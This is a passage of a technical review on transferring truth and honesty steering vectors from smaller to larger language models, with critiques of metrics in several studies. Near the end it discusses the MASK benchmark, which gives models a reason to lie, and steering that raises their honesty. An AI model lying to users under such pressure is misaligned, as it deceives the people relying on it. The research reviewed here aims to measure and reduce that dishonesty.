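Performance gap recovered normally uses the weak supervisor's score as its floor, which here is the aligned 7B model's 31.2%. For steering, the untreated target is another reasonable floor. Using the aligned model of the target's size as the ceiling gives these values for Llama 2:

| Target | Floor: untreated target | Floor: 7B source |
|---|---|---|
| 13B | 18.6 / 18.9 = 0.98 | 5.3 / 5.6 = 0.95 |
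| 70B | 11.8 / 8.1 = 1.46 | 2.7 / −1.0 = −2.7 |

The ratio measures how much of the benefit of alignment training the vector reproduces if the first floor is used, and how far the steered model surpassed its supervisor if the second is used. The choice of floor hardly matters for the 13B model, because it scored almost the same as its ceiling. For the 70B model, the ratio with the second floor is meaningless. The ceiling is below that floor, so the ratio is negative even though the steered model scored higher than both.

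The main problem with the 70B result is its ceiling, the aligned 70B model's score. That model scored 6.6 points lower than the aligned 13B one, so its score is a poor estimate of what the larger model could achieve. The performance gap recovered (PGR) of 1.46 is therefore weak evidence of how well the steering worked.

The two floors aren't fully comparable. The source and target answered the same questions under the same scoring rule, but the evaluation used a chat-style template, which suits an aligned model better than a base one. An MC1 question typically has four or five options, so guessing would score a little over 20%, and the 13B base model scored below that. The wrong options are common misconceptions, to which a base model may assign a higher probability than to the truth. A prompt better suited to base models might raise the untreated score. If it raised the 70B model's untreated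 score to 27% and changed nothing else, PGR would rise from 1.46 to about 2.2, even though steering had improved the score by less.

A more serious limitation is that the honesty vector came from TruthfulQA's own questions. Dong and colleagues didn't use the answers, but the vector could still have captured something specific to these questions, such as wariness about trick questions. They also computed another vector by putting the same two instructions before facts written by GPT-4. That vector raised the 13B base model only to 21.8% and the 70B one to 25.1%, which lowers PGR, with the untreated target as the floor, to 0.21 and 0.37. The steered 13B model was also 9.4 points less accurate than the 7B source.

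The fact-based vector had a small effect, adding about 3 to 4 points in the 13B and 70B models, whether base or aligned. The map doesn't seem to be the cause, because the scores were only slightly higher (22.6% and 25.7%) when the vector came from the aligned model of the target's own size.

### The transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose an explanation for why such maps work. They suggest that models with the same tokenizer and training data learn the same underlying features, such as whether a text is in French, and that each model stores a compressed version of these features in its own coordinates. If both models activate the same features to the same degree, a linear map can recover the features from the small model's activation and re-encode them for the large one:

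h_large ≈ A h_small + p

A is a matrix and p is a constant offset. Gemma-2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2 9B's have 3,584, so vectors mapped from the smaller model can cover at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions. If the larger model represents some kinds of truth only in the remaining dimensions, the mapped vectors can't capture them.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that activations mapped from a small model only roughly approximate those of a larger one. They started processing text in Gemma-2 2B, mapped the activations into the 9B model partway through, and had the larger model predict the next token. The prediction loss was 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the small model alone and 2.36 for the large one. They also transferred steering vectors that change the language of a response. These worked nearly as well as the larger model's own vectors for some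 languages, but hardly worked at all for others.

Bello and colleagues tested their hypothesis by mapping steering vectors from Gemma-2 2B to 9B. They fitted the map on 10 million tokens of ordinary text and used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about attitudes and personality, including narcissism, openness and whether the model believes humans are watching it. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for one answer from its score for the other. They then compared these differences when steering the 9B model with its own vector and with the mapped one. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across the question sets.

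These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both conditions start from the same model's unsteered scores. Suppose the unsteered score differences on three questions are −2, 0 and 2. The model's own vector raises each by 1, to −1, 1 and 3, and the mapped vector leaves them unchanged. The correlation between the two sets of steered scores is still 1. A better test would subtract the unsteered scores from both sets before correlating them.

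Bello and colleagues also report the mean squared difference between the two conditions, which would be 1 in this example. Their values ranged from 0.005 to 0.096, so the two conditions typically differed by about 0.07 to 0.31. This supports the hypothesis if the model's own vector changed the scores by much more than that. None of the question sets tests factual accuracy, so the results don't show that a truth direction would transfer as well.

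Their method also adds the offset p to the mapped steering vector, although the offset should cancel. A steering vector is the difference between two average activations, and mapping both gives

(A h₁ + p) − (A h₀ + p) = A (h₁ − h₀)

For example, suppose A leaves vectors unchanged and the offset p is (0, 3). An honesty vector of (1, 0) and its opposite, (−1, 0), should both stay the same. With the offset added, they become (1, 3) and (−1, 3), which are only 37 degrees apart. The size of the error depends on how large the offset is compared with the mapped vector. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem because their map has no offset, and Chen and colleagues leave theirs out when they transfer vectors.

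### Truth steering between newer models

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) is the closest recent test of ConTrans's main claim. It moves truth directions between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and uses each direction for both probing and steering.

Steering vectors and probes need different translations unless the map between the models is a pure rotation. Suppose the larger model stores the same two numbers as the smaller one, but with the first multiplied by 10. A steering vector of (1, 1) must become (10, 1) to produce the same change, while a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to undo the stretch and give the same score. Sadeghi and Becker therefore multiply steering vectors by the map from source to target, and probes by the transpose of the map from target to source.

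They measured steering by how much it raised the score of the correct TruthfulQA answer relative to the best wrong one. A stronger push changes more of everything, so they compared vectors at the strength where each changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. The table shows how much of the effect of the target's own direction survived the transfer:

| Source and target | Probing kept | Steering kept |
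|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B to Qwen 9B | 81% | 64% |
| Llama 8B to Gemma 12B | 89% | 44% |
| Qwen 9B to Llama 8B | 83% | 54% |
| Qwen 9B to Gemma 12B | 88% | 53% |
| Gemma 12B to Llama 8B | 91% | 62% |
| Gemma 12B to Qwen 9B | 89% | 69% |

Steering transferred less well than probing in all six pairs. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because AUROC changes little near its maximum, so a probe can become much worse at separating true from false and still appear to keep most of its performance. Sadeghi and Becker corrected for this with a measure that doesn't saturate, and probing still transferred better in every pair.

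Some of the loss in steering may come from the map. It was fitted on neutral sentences, and it explained 48% to 70% of the variance in new neutral sentences but only 13% to 26% in TruthfulQA answers. Fitting it on unlabelled answers from the task might therefore help.

A direction that works well as a probe can be a poor choice for steering, even without any transfer. In these three models, steering along the best truth probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference. Conversely, Gemma's mean difference steered the model towards true answers even though it barely separated them from false ones (AUROC 0.60).

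Probe accuracy is also a poor way to choose the layer. In Llama, the best probe's AUROC was 0.95 at layer 10 and 0.94 at layer 28, but the steering effect at layer 28 was about a fortieth of that at layer 10. This comparison is approximate because the allowed side effect differed between layers. Someone who chose the source direction and layer by probe accuracy could easily transfer a vector that has almost no effect.

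### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

These three models are similar in size. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested a much wider range, moving a vector from a 1.7B Qwen3 model to others with up to 235 billion parameters. The vector makes a reasoning model finish sooner by checking its work less often, but it doesn't represent truth.

Vitenko built it with a pair of models, one of which describes an activation in words while the other turns a description back into an activation. The descriptions came from 35 points in one solution where the model was about to write something like "Wait". Vitenko changed the end of each description to predict that the solution would simply continue, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and averaged the differences. During reasoning, the method adds the resulting vector at paragraph breaks. These are its effects on 400 maths questions,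 with the change in accuracy on harder competition problems in the last column:

| Model | Strength | Text saved | Change in accuracy | Change on competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.00 | 30% | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
| 8B | 0.75 | 32% | −0.1 points | −3.2 points |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30% | −0.6 points | −5.4 points |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35% | −0.8 points | −5.6 points |

Random vectors sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the shortening doesn't come from the maps or from disturbing the model. A simpler vector, the mean difference, measures the loss from transfer more directly. In the 8B model, a mean-difference vector computed from its own activations shortened the text by 26.7%, and one mapped from the 1.7B model shortened it by 22.0%, or about 82% as much. The largest model has nearly 140 times as many parameters as the source model, so the capability gap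 is also much closer to the one that motivates weak supervision.

The losses on competition problems show that a vector's faults can transfer with it. The vector suppressed both necessary and unnecessary checks, and larger models didn't reliably avoid the losses. A truth vector that also makes answers more evasive might do so in every model steered with it.

Reading the larger models through the small one worked only partly. Vitenko mapped activations from the 8B and 30B models into the 1.7B model's space, had the small model's pair describe them in words, and turned the descriptions back into activations. The reconstructed activations explained 33% and 39% of the variance in the originals, compared with 63% for the 1.7B model's own activations. The maps alone kept 58% and 69%, so some of the loss came from converting activations to words and back. The descriptions also contained little that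 was specific to the larger models. They only weakly reflected where a larger model was more likely than the 1.7B model to start doubting its work, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.19.

This seems to conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that reading transfers better than steering, but the two studies tested different kinds of reading. A truth probe needs only one number from each activation, while a written description has to preserve as much of the activation as possible. Vitenko's result is a reason not to expect a small model to describe a larger model's activations in words, but it doesn't imply that a mapped truth probe would fail.

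### Accuracy or style

The correct answer on TruthfulQA is often to reject a misleading question, so a vector that makes a model more cautious could raise the score without making it more accurate. The effect is ambiguous in one example from Dong and colleagues. The question asks which Western countries give workers shorter paid holidays than the United States, and none do. Without steering, the aligned 13B model replied that the question made no sense. With the 7B model's vector, it correctly wrote that American law doesn't require paid holidays, but then continued with nonsense such as "each teamed with doll of the company 's founding".

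More recent studies have better checks against changes of style, though they steer each model with a vector from its own activations:

- *Evasiveness.* *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that avoids every question scores badly. Steering raised this score by about 17% in Llama 3 8B, and more than 96% of answers remained informative.
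- *Disturbance.* *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compares a truth vector with a random one. The truth vector consistently improved TruthfulQA scores in two 7B models, while the random vector raised their multiple-choice scores by only 0.1 and 0.4 points.
- *Other tasks.* *REAL* (2025) selects the attention heads to steer using TruthfulQA, then uses the same heads on two other tests. Steering them gave more exactly correct answers than no steering, which caution alone is unlikely to do.

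These results make it unlikely that truth steering changes only a model's tone. Nobody has run the same checks on a truth vector from a smaller model, and most studies of steering across models wouldn't show whether only the tone had changed. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) points out that these studies usually test safety or style with crude measures, such as whether the response contains a typical refusal phrase. It instead scores transferred vectors by whether the model answers reasoning problems correctly.

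Studies are also hard to compare because TruthfulQA has changed. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses the 2025 release, which has 791 questions with two options each, so guessing gives 50%. A score of 36.5%, which was a success for ConTrans, would be worse than guessing on this version.

### Steering without new knowledge

A vector added to every answer contains no facts about any particular question, so it can only help the strong model use what it already represents. Dong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from experiments with emotion vectors in five Pythia models. The two smallest models, with 14 and 70 million parameters, did not supply useful vectors or respond to vectors from larger models. Plots of activations showed clear separation between emotions only in models with at least 410 million parameters. Dong and colleagues suggest that steering shifts a model along a direction it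 already has, and doubt that steering would improve coding or reasoning.

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether steering could bring out facts that a model sometimes recalls. They selected questions about obscure subjects that a model answered wrongly by default but correctly in at least one of five further attempts. They steered with a vector for "unknown", computed from the difference between questions the model could and couldn't answer. This corrected 3% to 11% of the wrong answers, but a random vector corrected 6% to 9%. The estimates are rough because each model had only 33 to 71 such questions.

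The vector increased the share of "I don't know" responses by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where a model gave varying wrong answers, but by only 2 to 5 points where the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. A vector from another model produced 30% to 79% of the larger increase. Steering could therefore help a supervisor remove guesses, but it would leave most of the confident mistakes.

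Steering adds no knowledge, but that matters less if the strong model already has the answer and isn't giving it. The MASK benchmark tests for this by giving models a reason to lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) steered seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, again using each model's own vectors. Spreading the steering over many layers, with the most in the middle, raised the honesty of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8% to 38.0%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three methods raised the honesty of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were smaller on types of question not used to build the vectors.

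A small model's honesty vector could help in such cases, since the strong model would supply the facts. MASK would be a better test of ConTrans than TruthfulQA because it separates honesty from knowledge.

### Choosing the strength and the layer

Steering has to be strong enough to change the model's behavior without making its text incoherent. Dong and colleagues used a similar vector to prevent toxic responses. At a high enough strength, it eliminated these responses but often made the model write nonsense. They chose the strength using a small validation set from the same benchmark.

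The right strength also varies between models. Vitenko's 235B model used twice the strength of the 30B one, and at a strength of 2 it reached its length limit in 39% of attempts, because steering too strongly makes a model repeat itself. The direction came from the small model, but Vitenko chose each strength by testing the large model on maths questions with known answers, ruling out any strength that lowered accuracy by more than one point.

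The choice of layer can determine whether steering helps. Góral and colleagues used a quarter of the MASK benchmark to choose the layer and strength. Steering at a single layer still lowered honesty from 27.0% to 24.4% in a 7B Qwen model and from 23.4% to 20.9% in a 14B one. In Mistral 7B, it raised honesty from 18.9% to 40.7%, more than spreading it across layers did. Their final scores cover the whole benchmark, including the quarter used for tuning, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

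More data makes steering more reliable. *LinEAS* (2025) reports that two methods raised MC1 accuracy by up to nearly five points with 1,024 examples. With only 32 examples, one of the methods left two Qwen models less accurate than without steering and badly damaged a small Gemma model's general knowledge.

Without correct answers, a user could still limit the side effects of steering by setting its strength according to how much it changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences, the measure Sadeghi and Becker use to compare vectors. But the user couldn't tell from this whether the model's answers had become more truthful.
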